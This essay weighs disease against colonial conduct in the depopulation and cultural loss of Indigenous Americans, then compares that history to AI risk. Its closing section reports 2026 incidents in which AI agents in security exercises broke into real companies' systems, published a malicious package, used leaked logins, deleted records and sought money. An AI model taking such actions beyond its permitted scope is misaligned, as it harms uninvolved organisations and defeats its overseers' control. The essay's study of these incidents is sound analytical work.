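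This link is plausible, but it is a poor check on the headcount. The amount of carbon depends on how much land each person farmed, and earlier researchers used models that differ on that by a factor of about 35. Half of the 24 charcoal records that Koch and colleagues examined show less burning in the 1500s, which fits with fewer farmers clearing fields, but some researchers attribute the decline to a wetter climate. Robert Dull, a paleoecologist outside the team, told Eos that a study of a whole hemisphere loses the detail. Forest also grows back the same way whether the farmer died of measles, starved or moved to a mission.

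### Why a total cannot show the cause

Koch and colleagues write in their summary that European epidemics removed 90 percent of the population. They are more careful in their longer discussion, where they list warfare, slavery and famine among the reasons the loss was so large. They don't try to separate the effects of these causes, which can't be done by subtracting a later population count from an earlier one.

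Subtracting the Indigenous population of 1600 from that of 1492 measures how far births fell short of deaths, not how many people died, since nearly everyone alive in 1492 would have died by 1600 anyway. It also counts some living people as missing, such as the children of Spanish fathers and Indigenous mothers, whom officials often no longer listed as Indians.

Livi Bacci (2003), in *Las múltiples causas de la catástrofe*, points out that the larger the population one assumes for 1492, the more the collapse seems to need a single overwhelming cause. If tens of millions died, a few thousand Spaniards could not have killed them with swords or overwork, so disease must have. With a smaller starting population, hunger and forced labour become much more credible as causes.

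### Hispaniola

Modern estimates of Hispaniola's population in 1492 range from 60,000 to more than 8 million (Cook 2002, *Sickness, Starvation, and Death in Early Hispaniola*). The lowest estimate leaves out the people who died before the Spaniards began counting. The highest comes from projecting backwards from a disputed tribute count of 1496, on the assumption that the population had been falling steeply since Columbus landed. Cook doesn't trust Las Casas's figures, which run into the millions.

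The Spanish counted about 60,000 Taíno in 1508. The table shows how their number would have changed over the previous sixteen years from four different starting populations.

| Taíno in 1492 | Share lost by 1508 | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 40 percent | 3 percent |
| 300,000 | 80 percent | 10 percent |
| 1 million | 94 percent | 16 percent |
| 8 million | 99 percent | 26 percent |

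Hunger, overwork and low birth rates could shrink a population by 3 percent a year, but a loss of 26 percent a year is very hard to explain without repeated epidemics.

Livi Bacci makes a similar point about food. He supposes that in 1502 there were 3,000 Spaniards and 150,000 Taíno, that each Taíno grew about enough for one person, and that each Spaniard ate or wasted three times as much. Feeding the Spaniards would then have taken about 13 percent of what the other Taíno needed. If the Spaniards also sent 12,000 men to the gold mines, the share rises to 36 percent, which he calls unbearable. With ten times as many Taíno and the same demands, it would have been only 3 percent. He treats these figures as illustrations, but they show why the same Spanish demands might starve a small population and have little effect on a large one. For Mexico in 1570, with some 20,000 Europeans and 3.3 million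 Indigenous people, he estimates about 4 percent even if farmers there produced no surplus, and concludes that the population decline must have had other causes, such as epidemics.

Genetic evidence has since made the very high figures for Hispaniola hard to defend. In a 2021 paper in *Nature*, Daniel Fernandes, Kendra Sirak and colleagues analysed the genomes of 174 people who had lived in and around the Caribbean, mostly before contact. In a small population, parents are often distant cousins, and their children inherit matching stretches of DNA from both sides. The team used the number and length of these stretches to estimate the effective population size, meaning the size of an idealized population that would show the same pattern. Their estimate for Hispaniola and Puerto Rico together was at most about 8,000. Actual populations are larger than effective ones, but the team thought they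 were unlikely to be more than ten times larger, which gives an upper limit of about 80,000 people. The team also found 19 pairs of relatives who had lived on different islands. *Continuity and discontinuity in Native American populations*, a review of ancient DNA from the Americas, describes the islanders as small, highly connected populations.

A later reanalysis, *Haplotype-based inference of recent effective population size*, used a different method on 71 of the Caribbean genomes and found roughly similar sizes for the centuries just before contact. But both methods measure generations that lived before 1492, so they could miss late growth, and the factor of ten is a rule of thumb. The ceiling is also hard to reconcile with the Spanish count. If 60,000 Taíno were still alive on Hispaniola alone in 1508, after years of war and famine, a starting population of 80,000 for two islands seems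 too small for the losses that every witness described. The DNA is strong evidence against a population in the millions, but weaker evidence against one of two or three hundred thousand.

The cause of the Taíno deaths is also uncertain. The first smallpox epidemic that historians generally accept began in December 1518, among enslaved Africans in the mines. Indigenous Mexico's *Smallpox Comes to the Americas (1507-1524)* reports that a third of the remaining Indigenous people on the island had died by the following May. It also lists an outbreak in 1507, which other accounts don't support. Most of the Taíno had already died by 1518, so some historians have looked for an earlier epidemic.

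Francisco Guerra, in *The Earliest American Epidemic*, proposed influenza, which he thought came from the eight sows that Columbus took aboard in the Canary Islands in 1493. Cook objects that there is no evidence that the pigs or the crew fell ill on the crossing. He relies instead on letters by Columbus that turned up with a bookseller in Tarragona in the 1980s. The letters mention smallpox, and Cook thinks that some of the Taíno interpreters returning with Columbus in 1493 may have had it. If smallpox had spread widely then, many adults should have been immune in 1518, which counts somewhat against Cook's suggestion, though by 1518 many of the people on Hispaniola were captives from other islands.

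The Spanish count of 1514 is more revealing. Only 1,592 of the 25,303 Taíno it listed, or 6 percent, were children, who usually made up a third or more of a pre-industrial population. Colonists were interested in workers and may not have listed every child, but even if they missed two out of three, the true share would have been only about 17 percent. Either very few children were being born or very few were surviving, so the Taíno were not replacing themselves, whatever diseases were present.

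### Three meanings of "no immunity"

The usual explanation for the deaths elsewhere is that Indigenous Americans had no immunity. In *Virgin Soils Revisited* (2003), the physician and historian David Jones accepts that epidemics caused a large share of the deaths, but asks why they were so deadly. He argues that "no immunity" covers three different claims, each with its own evidence and its own implications for who was responsible.

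*Inherited resistance* would mean that Europeans had genes that helped them survive smallpox or measles, because over many generations people without those genes had died. Jones doubts there had been enough time for this, because smallpox and measles probably reached Europe only in the second or third century, some fifty generations before Columbus. In the 1960s the geneticist James Neel studied measles among the Yanomami of Venezuela and Brazil, who had never had it before, and found no innate vulnerability to it. One study in India found that children with type A blood were seven times as likely as other children to catch smallpox. Nearly all Indigenous Americans have type O, so on that evidence they should have been less vulnerable to smallpox.

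Jones takes one genetic idea more seriously. The immunologist Francis Black observed that Indigenous Americans differ less from one another in certain immune genes than Europeans or Africans do. A measles virus adapted to one person's immune system may therefore be more dangerous to the next. Jones considers this plausible but speculative, and thinks we may never know how much inherited differences contributed, because the populations had mixed for centuries before anyone could test them.

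Ancient DNA has since suggested that he was a little too pessimistic. In 2016 John Lindo and colleagues compared the DNA of people buried on the coast of British Columbia before contact with that of their living Tsimshian relatives. One variant of an immune gene was common before contact and much rarer afterwards, which may mean that people who carried it were more likely to die. This suggests that genes affected who died in at least one place, but it doesn't show how large the effect was.

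*Acquired immunity* comes from having had a disease before. In European cities most people caught smallpox and measles as children, and the survivors were protected. Without that protection, adults and children of any ancestry fall ill together, as in the outbreaks that Crosby described. Smallpox returned to Iceland in 1707 after a long absence and killed 18,000 of about 50,000 people, though the population was European. But acquired immunity gives lasting protection against only some diseases. People can catch influenza or bacterial pneumonia repeatedly, and pneumonia existed in the Americas before 1492.

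*Poor living conditions* make any infection worse. A badly fed child is much more likely to die of measles, which also makes the child eat less. Measles killed more than 20 percent of infected soldiers in the American Civil War and 40 percent during the siege of Paris in 1870–71, although it had been common in Europe for centuries. At Jamestown, 80 percent of the colonists died between 1607 and 1625, despite supposedly having every immunological advantage.

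If inherited weakness was the main cause, well-meaning visitors would have been almost as deadly as conquerors. If the main cause was lack of previous exposure, the first epidemic would have been terrible whoever brought it, but food and nursing would have saved some of the sick. If the main cause was living conditions, the death toll depended heavily on what the colonists did. Saying only that the victims had "no immunity" leaves unclear which cause is meant, and this vagueness can be convenient. Jones gives the example of white doctors in South Africa who explained tuberculosis among Black miners by saying that Africans were virgin soil for the disease, which drew attention away from conditions in the mines.

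Jones's own case rests mainly on how much the losses varied. On the coast of Peru, one person was left for every 58 before contact, compared with one for every 3.4 in the Peruvian highlands. Around Huamanga, in the Andes, the population fell by 20 percent between 1532 and 1570. In Central America, one person was left for about every 5 in Chiapas, now part of Mexico, and one for every 40 in Nicaragua. Jones thinks such large differences among fairly similar peoples most likely reflect social conditions.

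This is persuasive up to a point. Many of the worst losses were in hot lowlands, where malaria from the Old World spread easily, and altitude would have protected highlanders whatever the Spaniards did. Jones also admits that even the mildest of these ratios are enormous. A ratio of 4 to 1 means three-quarters of the people were gone. He says it is defensible to attribute this high minimum loss either to a shared biological weakness or to a shared experience of hunger and conquest.

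### Pueblos, missions and refugee towns

*Beyond Germs* (2015), a collection edited by Catherine Cameron, Paul Kelton and Alan Swedlund, applies the argument to particular places in North America. According to *Devastation beyond germs* (Decker 2017), the book's central claim is that disease contributed to depopulation but was not necessarily the dominant factor. Kelton argues that war reduced the Cherokee population more than smallpox did. During the Cherokee war with the British in 1759–61, soldiers burned Cherokee towns and crops, and smallpox spread among hungry refugees crowded into the remaining villages. Clark Larsen describes how Spanish institutions in Florida damaged people's health over generations. George Milner warns that an abandoned village doesn't prove that its people died, because some groups had moved to find food.

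Decker, a geographer who studies infectious disease, finds the book convincing but insular, because most of its contributors are anthropologists. She would have liked it to include demographers, Native scholars and experts on infection. Swedlund, who wrote the chapter on New England, admits to a more basic problem. The historical reports are too poor to support firm conclusions about how many people lived there. This weakens claims that disease was a secondary cause as much as claims that it was the only one.

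The Jemez pueblos of northern New Mexico are a rare place where archaeologists can date the decline. For *Native American depopulation, reforestation, and fire regimes in the Southwest United States* (2016), Matthew Liebmann and colleagues used airborne lasers to map the rubble of 18 ancestral sites. They estimated how many people each site had housed from the volume of its collapsed walls, and used tree rings to date when trees began to grow on the ruins. The population fell by 87 percent, but not until nearly a century after first contact with Spaniards.

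According to SMU, one researcher's university, there were still about 6,500 Jemez people in the 1620s, when Franciscan priests built missions among them. Fewer than 900 remained in the 1690s. The researchers attribute the decline to a combination of epidemics, violence and famine. *Multiscale perspectives of fire, climate and humans in western North America* explains that the Spaniards also moved people from their mesa-top villages to the missions. Estimating deaths from the empty villages alone would therefore give too high a number. Those seventy years also included the Pueblo Revolt of 1680 and the Spanish reconquest, and some of the missing people had gone to live among the Navajo.

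The population at Jemez collapsed when people lived under Spanish rule, but not after brief encounters with Spaniards. This counts against Dobyns's high estimates, which assume that epidemics spread across the continent far ahead of Europeans. It doesn't rule out such epidemics elsewhere. Linda Newson, in *Demographic Collapse of Native Peoples* (1993), considers the Inca epidemic of the 1520s a well-documented case, although Livi Bacci calls it a daring hypothesis.

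### The Mexican epidemic of 1545

The case that disease was the main killer is strongest for central Mexico. Even there, historians dispute the toll of the first smallpox epidemic, in 1520. Francis Brooks argued that it was mild, like the outbreaks Europeans were used to, whereas Robert McCaa defends the view that it killed on a vast scale in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*. The epidemics of 1545 and 1576, which the Nahua called *cocoliztli*, or "pest", were worse. *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues, 2002) estimates that together they killed between 7 and 17 million people, compared with 5 to 8 million for smallpox in 1519–20.

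Nobody knew what disease *cocoliztli* was, but in 2018 Vågene, Herbig and colleagues reported a strong candidate in *Salmonella enterica genomes from victims of a major sixteenth-century epidemic in Mexico*: *Salmonella enterica* Paratyphi C, which causes a fever similar to typhoid. They took DNA from the teeth of people in an Oaxaca cemetery that dates from the 1545 epidemic, compared it with the genomes of known bacteria and DNA viruses, and found Paratyphi C in several of the dead.

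The germ probably came from Europe. *A 3,000-year-old, basal S. enterica lineage from Bronze Age Xinjiang* reports that researchers have found it in a skeleton from thirteenth-century Norway, and *Salmonella enterica from a soldier from the 1652 siege of Barcelona* describes the same lineage in a soldier who died besieging Barcelona in 1652.

However, the test could not detect RNA viruses, which include those that cause measles, influenza and the haemorrhagic fevers. Acuna-Soto and colleagues had argued that *cocoliztli* was a haemorrhagic fever native to Mexico, which rodents carried and drought made worse. Vågene's team found no sign of such a virus, but their test would have missed it. In 2021 *Ancient viral genomes reveal introduction of human pathogenic viruses into Mexico* still described the cause of the deadliest epidemics as unknown.

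The cause of *cocoliztli* affects who was responsible for it. If it was a native fever, the largest epidemics in the hemisphere's most populous region were not virgin-soil epidemics, and Europeans didn't bring them, even unwittingly. If it was Paratyphi C, Europeans did bring it, but the disease spreads through dirty water and food, so it would have been worst where people were crowded and hungry.

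### Whether the survivors had children

Koch and colleagues argue that a loss of 95 percent is possible because at least eight major diseases reached the Americas, and new diseases commonly kill 30 percent of a population. Eight such losses in a row would leave about 6 percent of the people. But this assumes that the population does not recover at all between epidemics, and Koch told Eos that populations tend to "bounce back fairly quickly" from smaller collapses.

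If five epidemics strike a population over a century, twenty years apart, and each kills 30 percent of the people then alive, the population's final size depends mainly on how much it grows or shrinks between epidemics.

| Yearly change between epidemics | Share of the original population left after 100 years |
|---|---|
| Shrinks by 1 percent | 6 percent |
| No change | 17 percent |
| Grows by 1 percent | 45 percent |
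| Grows by 1.8 percent | 100 percent |

Each epidemic kills the same share of people, 30 percent, in every row. Growth of 1 percent a year for twenty years then increases the surviving population by about 22 percent, so each cycle ends with 0.7 × 1.22, or 85 percent, of the people it began with. If births fall slightly below deaths between epidemics, the population almost disappears.

A collapse on this scale does not require epidemics. Jones calculates that a population shrinking by 2.3 percent every year loses 90 percent of its people in a century. In a town of 1,000 people, that means 23 more deaths than births in the first year, which a passing traveller might not notice.

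Forced labour and displacement could also do damage between epidemics. A man who spends most of the year in a distant mine isn't at home to father children or plant a field. A hungry woman conceives less easily, and her baby is less likely to live. Livi Bacci adds that colonists took many Indigenous women into their own households, and any children they had there often grew up in colonial society. He considers these losses especially important because they made a community less able to recover from the next epidemic. The 1514 count on Hispaniola, in which 6 percent of the people were children, looks like an extreme case.

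Livi Bacci found that the Guaraní of Paraguay, by contrast, flourished despite repeated epidemics. Many lived in crowded Jesuit missions, but the Jesuits kept away most slave raiders and colonists seeking labour, and the Guaraní married young and had many children. The missions held about 141,000 people in 1732. Epidemics and famine roughly halved their population within a decade, but it then began to grow again. In Peru, Livi Bacci thinks civil wars were the main cause of decline in the first two decades of Spanish rule.

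### How much of the harm was unwitting

Harm counts as unwitting if it would have happened even with newcomers who wished the inhabitants well. The recovery example gives a rough way to apply this test to a whole century. If the population shrinks by 1 percent a year between epidemics under colonial rule, it loses 94 percent of its people over the century. If it instead grows by 1 percent a year between epidemics under kind newcomers, it loses 55 percent. On these assumptions, nearly 60 percent of the loss under colonial rule would have happened anyway and was therefore unwitting.

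Kind newcomers would also have fed and nursed the sick. If that had cut the deaths in each epidemic from 30 percent to 25, the population would have lost only 36 percent over the century, and the unwitting share would have fallen below 40 percent. A small change in how many of the sick survive therefore changes the unwitting share a lot. The true death rates are uncertain by much more than five percentage points, so any single percentage for the hemisphere would be false precision. But a claim that nearly all or hardly any of the loss was unwitting would be hard to defend.

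The share also varied greatly from place to place. It was probably highest in the first smallpox epidemic in central Mexico. Peaceful traders would eventually have started that epidemic too, though the siege of Tenochtitlan added hunger to it. The share was also high on the north-west coast, where smallpox arrived before most people there had met a European. On Hispaniola it was probably low, unless Cook is right about 1493. At Jemez and among the Cherokee, disease and colonial conduct were so entangled that separating them may not make much sense. Even the arrival of a germ could depend on what colonists chose to do. Smallpox reached Hispaniola's mines with people shipped there by slave traders. The traders didn't know they were carrying the virus to a new population, but well-meaning newcomers would not have run a slave trade.

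Better evidence could narrow the range. Parish registers that record both baptisms and burials can show whether a community shrank because more people died or because fewer were born. Surveys like the one at Jemez could date the decline in other regions, and methods that recover traces of RNA viruses from old bones or tissue could settle what *cocoliztli* was. The most useful comparison would be between neighbouring communities that had the same diseases but different labour systems. The Andes offer one, because some provinces had to send men to the mines at Potosí and others did not. But many people moved to the exempt provinces to escape the draft, so a village's population may have fallen because people left rather than because they died.

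## How cultures were lost, and whether anyone meant it

Many Indigenous people who survived the epidemics and forced labour later lost their language, their religion or their own form of government. The motives behind these losses are often easier to establish than the cause of an epidemic, because the priests and officials who worked hardest to end Indigenous ways of life usually wrote down their reasons. But a good deal of Indigenous culture also disappeared without anyone attacking it.

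### Books and shrines

In May 1562, Franciscan friars near Maní, in Yucatán, learned that baptized Maya had been praying to idols in a cave for rain and deer. Diego de Landa, who headed the order there, began an inquisition. According to Archaeology's *Acts of Faith* (2025), the friars had investigated 6,300 people by July, many under torture, and punished more than 4,500. At least 157 died, and dozens killed themselves. At a public ceremony on 12 July, Landa made Maya leaders smash sacred objects their families had guarded for generations, and he burned 27 books. At most four Maya books are known today. Lost Coast Outpost's *Burning History* quotes Landa's explanation that the books he burned contained only "superstition and lies of the devil". He added that the Maya were deeply distressed to lose them.

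The Church in Peru was more systematic. From 1610 the archbishopric of Lima sent out inspectors, helped by Jesuits, to find the shrines and ancestral mummies that Andean communities still worshipped. Pablo Joseph de Arriaga, a Jesuit who travelled with one of the inspectors, published a manual for the work in 1621. *The Extirpation of Idolatry in Peru* (Arriaga, 1968), an English edition, reports that in a year and a half the inspector punished 669 religious specialists and took away 603 major sacred objects, 3,418 household ones and 617 mummies. According to Brown University, Arriaga told priests to burn what they could and scatter the ashes so that nothing would be left to worship.

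These numbers exaggerate the effect. Gareis (2004), in *Extirpación de idolatrías e identidad cultural en las sociedades andinas del Perú*, notes that the major campaigns stayed within the archbishopric of Lima and did not cover all of it. In 1657 Hernando Hacas Poma, an Andean priest in Cajatambo, testified that the Spaniards' god gave Indians nothing. He said people should keep sacrificing to their ancestors, even though the bishop had burned some of the mummies, because the ancestors' souls were immortal and still came to the sacrifice.

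### Schools

The United States and Canada tried to end Indigenous cultures by taking children from their families. *Federal Indian Boarding School Initiative Investigative Report Vol. II* (Newland, 2024) counts 417 boarding schools that the US government ran or supported between 1819 and 1969. Teachers commonly cut pupils' hair, gave them English names and punished them for speaking their own languages. When Hopi leaders in Arizona refused to send more children in 1894, cavalry arrested 19 of the leaders, and the government held them on Alcatraz Island until September 1895.

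The Equal Justice Initiative's *Federal Investigation Finds At Least 973 Children Died* repeats an estimate that more than 80 percent of Native school-age children were in boarding schools by 1926. That figure is probably too high, because by then more Native children attended ordinary public schools than government ones.

In Canada, about 150,000 children went to government-funded residential schools run by churches. In 2015, the country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission concluded that the schools were central to a policy of "cultural genocide" (CP24, *Canadians mark sixth annual National Day for Truth and Reconciliation*, 2026).

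The known number of deaths of Indigenous children at boarding schools keeps rising as researchers open more archives. The US Interior Department confirmed at least 973. The Washington Post found 3,104 between 1828 and 1970, according to Arizona Public Radio's *Washington Post documents more deaths of Native children in Arizona boarding schools* (2024). One of the Post's reporters told PBS in Brangham and Hudgins, *Investigation reveals higher death toll at Native American boarding schools*, that the department had used only federal records. Canada's commission first documented 3,200 deaths, and a memorial register listed 4,037 children by 2019, according to the University of Manitoba's *4,037 Indigenous children listed in Memorial Register* (2019). The National Centre for Truth and Reconciliation's *Honouring a sacred commitment* (2025) announced that researchers verified another 1,143 names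 in September 2025. The register still leaves out children who died while attending day schools.

Canadian officials intended Indigenous children to lose their languages at school, but most of the deaths there are better described as harm through disregard. In 1907 Peter Bryce, the chief medical officer of Canada's Indian department, reported that nearly a quarter of 1,537 pupils from prairie schools had died, mostly from tuberculosis. The department ignored most of his advice and kept the schools open. The deaths did not serve the officials' aim of producing English-speaking farmhands and servants, but preventing them would have cost money.

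### When the people who knew things died

Most Indigenous communities kept their history, law and medicine in memory, and sometimes only a few people knew a ceremony in full. The anthropologist Bruce Trigger argued that the epidemics of the 1630s hurt the Wendat especially badly because they killed so many elders, who led the villages and knew the rituals.

Suppose only three healers in a town know a ceremony, and five epidemics each kill 30 percent of the population. If the town trains replacements after each epidemic, the chance that any one epidemic kills all three healers is about 13 percent over the whole period. If it trains nobody, the chance that all three are dead by the end is 58 percent. These figures assume that the healers' deaths are independent. In reality, disease spread through households and often killed the old first, so the danger was greater.

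Colonial policy often stopped specialists from training successors. In Peru, an inspector punished 669 such specialists. The Spaniards also moved Andean villagers, whose numbers were falling fast, into planned towns. *Contested sacred ground and mistaken idioms* describes rooting out the older worship as one aim of the move.

The Mandan language disappeared more slowly. The few Mandan who survived the smallpox epidemic of 1837 joined two neighbouring peoples, the Hidatsa and the Arikara, and went on speaking Mandan for generations. The last fluent speaker, Edwin Benson, died in 2016. The epidemic had left so few families speaking Mandan that English and the boarding schools could end its use.

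### Muskets, paper and Spanish

In 1753 a Cherokee leader named Skiagunsta told the governor of South Carolina that his people could no longer make their own clothes and needed English guns and ammunition to hunt. Nobody had forced them to buy muskets, but muskets were useful, and a town without any was in danger from neighbours who had them. Within a few generations many people had stopped learning the older crafts. Traders mostly wanted deerskins and had no plan to end Cherokee craftsmanship. But in 1803 Thomas Jefferson wrote privately that he would be glad to see influential Indians run up debts at government trading posts, because they would then sell land to pay what they owed.

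The Incas kept records on khipus, sets of knotted cords. In 1583 a church council in Lima ordered priests to destroy khipus that recorded the old religion, but Spanish courts accepted others as evidence for decades. Most communities gradually switched to paper because officials could read it. Scholars can now read the numbers on many khipus, but not whatever else the knots recorded.

Languages have declined in a similar way. By common estimates, about 60 percent of Mexicans still spoke an Indigenous language when Spanish rule ended in 1821. The share was 16 percent in the 1930 census and 6 percent in the 2020 census. Many parents raised their children in Spanish because they wanted them to find work and escape contempt. These choices weren't entirely free, since Mexican schools also punished children for speaking Indigenous languages. The number of people who spoke an Indigenous language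 rose from about 2.3 million in 1930 to 7.4 million in 2020, but the number of Spanish speakers rose much faster.

### What survived

In 1992 the linguist Michael Krauss estimated how many of the languages that people still spoke in the Americas had stopped reaching children.

| Region | Languages still spoken | Children no longer learning them |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Canada | 187 | 149 (80 percent) |
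| Mexico and Central America | 300 | 50 (17 percent) |
| South America | 400 | 110 (27 percent) |

These figures leave out the languages that had already died. They also don't correspond to how violent the first conquests were, since Mexico and Peru have kept far more of their languages in daily use than the United States. One reason is that friars there learned Nahuatl and Quechua and preached in them, while schools further north punished children for speaking Indigenous languages. But the Indigenous populations of Mexico and the Andes were also much larger, which makes any language more likely to survive. Several million people speak Quechua today, and most Paraguayans speak Guaraní, including many who don't consider themselves Indigenous.

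Religions often survived by changing. *South American Indians* suggests that Andean people made sense of images of Christ and the saints partly through their beliefs about *huacas*, the sacred objects and places that the inspectors were trying to destroy.

Paul Kelton's work on the Cherokee also challenges the idea that epidemics discredited Native religion. He says in Diepenbrock (2015), *Book details misconceptions about smallpox's role in Native depopulation*, that smallpox "did not shatter Native belief systems". The trader James Adair described Cherokees with smallpox who died after sweating and then plunging into a river in 1738–39, and later writers took this as proof that Native medicine had failed. *Cherokee Medicine, Colonial Germs* describes a more practical response. The Cherokee added a seven-day smallpox ceremony that worked as a quarantine, because participants kept away from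 outsiders. They also learned to avoid Charles Town, the port where outbreaks often began. When vaccine arrived in the early 1800s, they adopted it and kept their own healers.

McMillen (2015), in *McMillen on Kelton, 'Cherokee Medicine, Colonial Germs'*, accepts most of this but thinks Kelton exaggerates how many historians blame germs alone. He also wanted more about the Cherokee's neighbours. The Cherokee were a large nation, and their population grew between 1721 and 1824. A people that had lost nine-tenths of its members would have found it much harder to keep its healers and invent new ceremonies.

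Some of the best tools for recovering lost knowledge come from missionaries. Diego de Landa asked Maya speakers to write down their signs for the sounds of the Spanish alphabet, and in 1952 the Soviet linguist Yuri Knorozov used Landa's notes to begin deciphering Maya writing. The Wampanoag language of Massachusetts had no native speakers left by the late nineteenth century. In the 1990s Jessie Little Doe Baird began reconstructing it, partly from a Bible that the missionary John Eliot and Native translators had published in 1663, and her daughter grew up speaking the language.

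More than 570 Native nations now deal with the United States as governments. Canada's prime minister issued his 2026 statement on the residential schools in nine Indigenous languages, as well as English and French. This shows respect, but the Indigenous languages will survive only if children learn them.

### Harm from people who meant to help

Arguments about AI usually picture the stronger party as either indifferent or hateful, and Landa was neither. He learned the Maya's language and walked alone for days through dangerous country to preach to them, and he didn't hate them, at least not as a people. Arriaga's translator, L. Clark Keating, observes that Arriaga wanted Andean people to understand that everything the priests did to them, including the punishments, was for their own good. Richard Henry Pratt, the army officer who founded the Carlisle boarding school in Pennsylvania in 1879,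 believed that Native children were as able as white ones. His aim was to "kill the Indian in him, and save the man".

These men deliberately set out to end a religion or a language, but they did this harm out of goodwill. In Yucatán, the colonists who held encomiendas often ignored Maya worship because they cared only about labour and tribute, so a Maya book was safer near them than near a friar who cared deeply about Maya souls.

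In the earlier example about land, a newcomer who gave more weight to the inhabitants' losses took less from them. This holds only if the newcomer recognizes the same losses the inhabitants do. Landa thought the Maya were better off without their books, so the more he cared about the Maya, the more reason he had to burn the books. Yudkowsky and Soares come close to this case when they imagine an AI that cares about the wrong thing, but people who compare AI to the colonizers usually mention conquistadors and smallpox and leave out the missionaries.

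Goodwill could also be mixed with self-interest. Francisco de Ávila, the priest whose reports set off the campaigns in Peru, apparently claimed to discover his parishioners' idolatry only after they had brought charges against him. Arriaga worried that Indians would doubt the inspectors' sincerity if priests kept the fine cloth they confiscated. Boarding-school pupils in the United States typically spent half the day doing manual work, which kept the schools' costs down.

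Francisco de Toral, who held equally strong beliefs, stopped the campaign in Yucatán. He arrived as the first bishop in October 1562, listened to complaints from both the Maya and the colonists, and overturned the sentences. But after Toral died, Landa came back as bishop, and a papal order protected him from anyone who wanted to reopen the matter. He punished more people than before. A well-meaning AI system with the wrong idea of what was good for people would likewise be much less dangerous if they could still overrule it.

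### Culture that no longer needs people

In the culture chapter of *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas and practices as things that compete to spread, somewhat as organisms do. Every idea and practice has so far needed people to carry it, and this has protected people in two ways. A good recipe or a fair way of settling disputes spreads because it helps those who adopt it, and a practice that ruins its adopters tends to disappear with them.

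AI systems that write, recommend and pass on cultural material would weaken both protections, because an idea could spread by being easy for machines to handle, whether or not it helped anyone. Culture would also change faster, so people would have less time to learn what to distrust. One early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and this material entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in other companies' models.

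Colonial history supports this argument. English settlers brought their own culture to the Ohio Valley, so it could spread there without benefiting the Shawnee. In central Mexico, nearly all of the friars' parishioners were Indigenous, and Christianity there adapted to them.

Kulveit and colleagues use Indigenous North Americans to illustrate the milder of two outcomes for human culture. Indigenous artists today have better tools and wider audiences than ever, yet their cultures are marginal in the countries around them. Human culture might similarly flourish while most of what matters happens outside it. In the worse outcome, machines produce a culture that people can neither understand nor benefit from.

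The example fits the milder outcome, but Indigenous cultures became marginal largely because governments took land and children, which is very different from the process the paper describes. The cultures' recovery also depended on political power. In 1966, for instance, Navajo parents and leaders took charge of a school at Rough Rock, Arizona, and had it teach in Navajo as well as English. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose this kind of power, so recovery could be harder than their example suggests.

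*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such gradual scenarios and notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This assumption matters less for culture than for the economy, because existing models already affect how people write.

### Writing with an American assistant

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) describes an experiment in which 118 people in India and the United States wrote short pieces on subjects such as a favourite food or festival. Some used a language model that suggested how to continue their sentences, and others wrote alone. The model tended to suggest pizza and Christmas. Indian participants accepted about 25 percent of its suggestions and Americans 19 percent, but the Indians had to correct the suggestions more often, so they saved less time. Indians who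 used the model also wrote in a more Western style, even about Indian subjects.

AI help can make writing more alike within one country too. In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser reported an experiment in which 293 people wrote very short stories. Readers rated the stories higher on average when the writers had received ideas from GPT-4, but those stories were also more like one another. Each writer had a good reason to take the help, and nobody intended the loss of variety.

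Users can correct some of the Western slant, but they have to know about it first. Yan Tao and colleagues compared the answers that several OpenAI models gave to international surveys of values with those of people around the world. The models' answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the newer models to answer as a person from a particular country brought their answers closer to those of people there in 71 to 81 percent of cases.

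These effects are much milder than what happened at Maní or Carlisle. The experiments measured only what people wrote for a study, and did not test whether Indian writers kept the Western style after they stopped using the model. Families usually take about three generations to lose a language, while a model can change a paragraph in seconds and a single update can reach millions of people. Nobody can bring back the burned Maya books, but a developer can reverse an update with the next one.

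No government forces people to use AI writing suggestions, and for now people lose little by turning them off. Kulveit and colleagues expect refusing to become harder as more of work and social life passes through AI systems. If they are right, the closest colonial parallel is the Mexican parents who raised their children in Spanish. They had good reasons to do so, but no say in which language employers and courts would use.

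## Whether AI systems already do harm through disregard

The comparison with the Americas involves an indifferent agent that keeps pursuing its goal when other people are in the way. An assistant that suggests pizza to an Indian writer doesn't fit, because it isn't pursuing anything at the writer's expense. For years, the examples of such an agent were imaginary, like Hawking's dam builder. In 2026, several companies found that their AI agents (models that work through long tasks on their own by using a computer) had broken into real organizations' systems while trying to finish a test.

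### Break-ins during security exercises

In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases involving its Claude models. In each case, the exercise was to retrieve a hidden piece of data from an invented company's computers. The model was told it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it connected. The models ran without the safeguards used in released versions, which is normal in such tests.

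In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 spent most of its run trying to publish a malicious program in the public repository from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen outside machines, probably all belonging to security firms that check new software, installed the program. The model used a login leaked by one firm's machine to enter that firm's live database. The repository removed the program within an hour.

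Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the invented one, copied its users' data and deleted records. When the test machine shut down on schedule, an unreleased research model lost its target, searched for it and broke into unrelated organizations' systems. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also broke into outside systems after being unable to abandon its task.

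Anthropic found no sign that any of the models tried to hide what they were doing, worked with other agents or pursued any goal beyond finishing the exercise. It later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The four cases come from seven runs of exercises in which a model was told to attack something, so they are weak evidence about ordinary use. However, Mythos 5 needed a phone number to open an account and looked for money to pay for one. This one detail matches the argument about side effects, because nobody had given the model the goal of getting money, but money would have helped with the task.

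### Whether the models knew

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three cases. The company then thought they were closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because Claude kept describing its surroundings as a simulation. On that view, Claude did harm unknowingly, like a trader unaware that he carries smallpox. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind about how much Claude's description proved.

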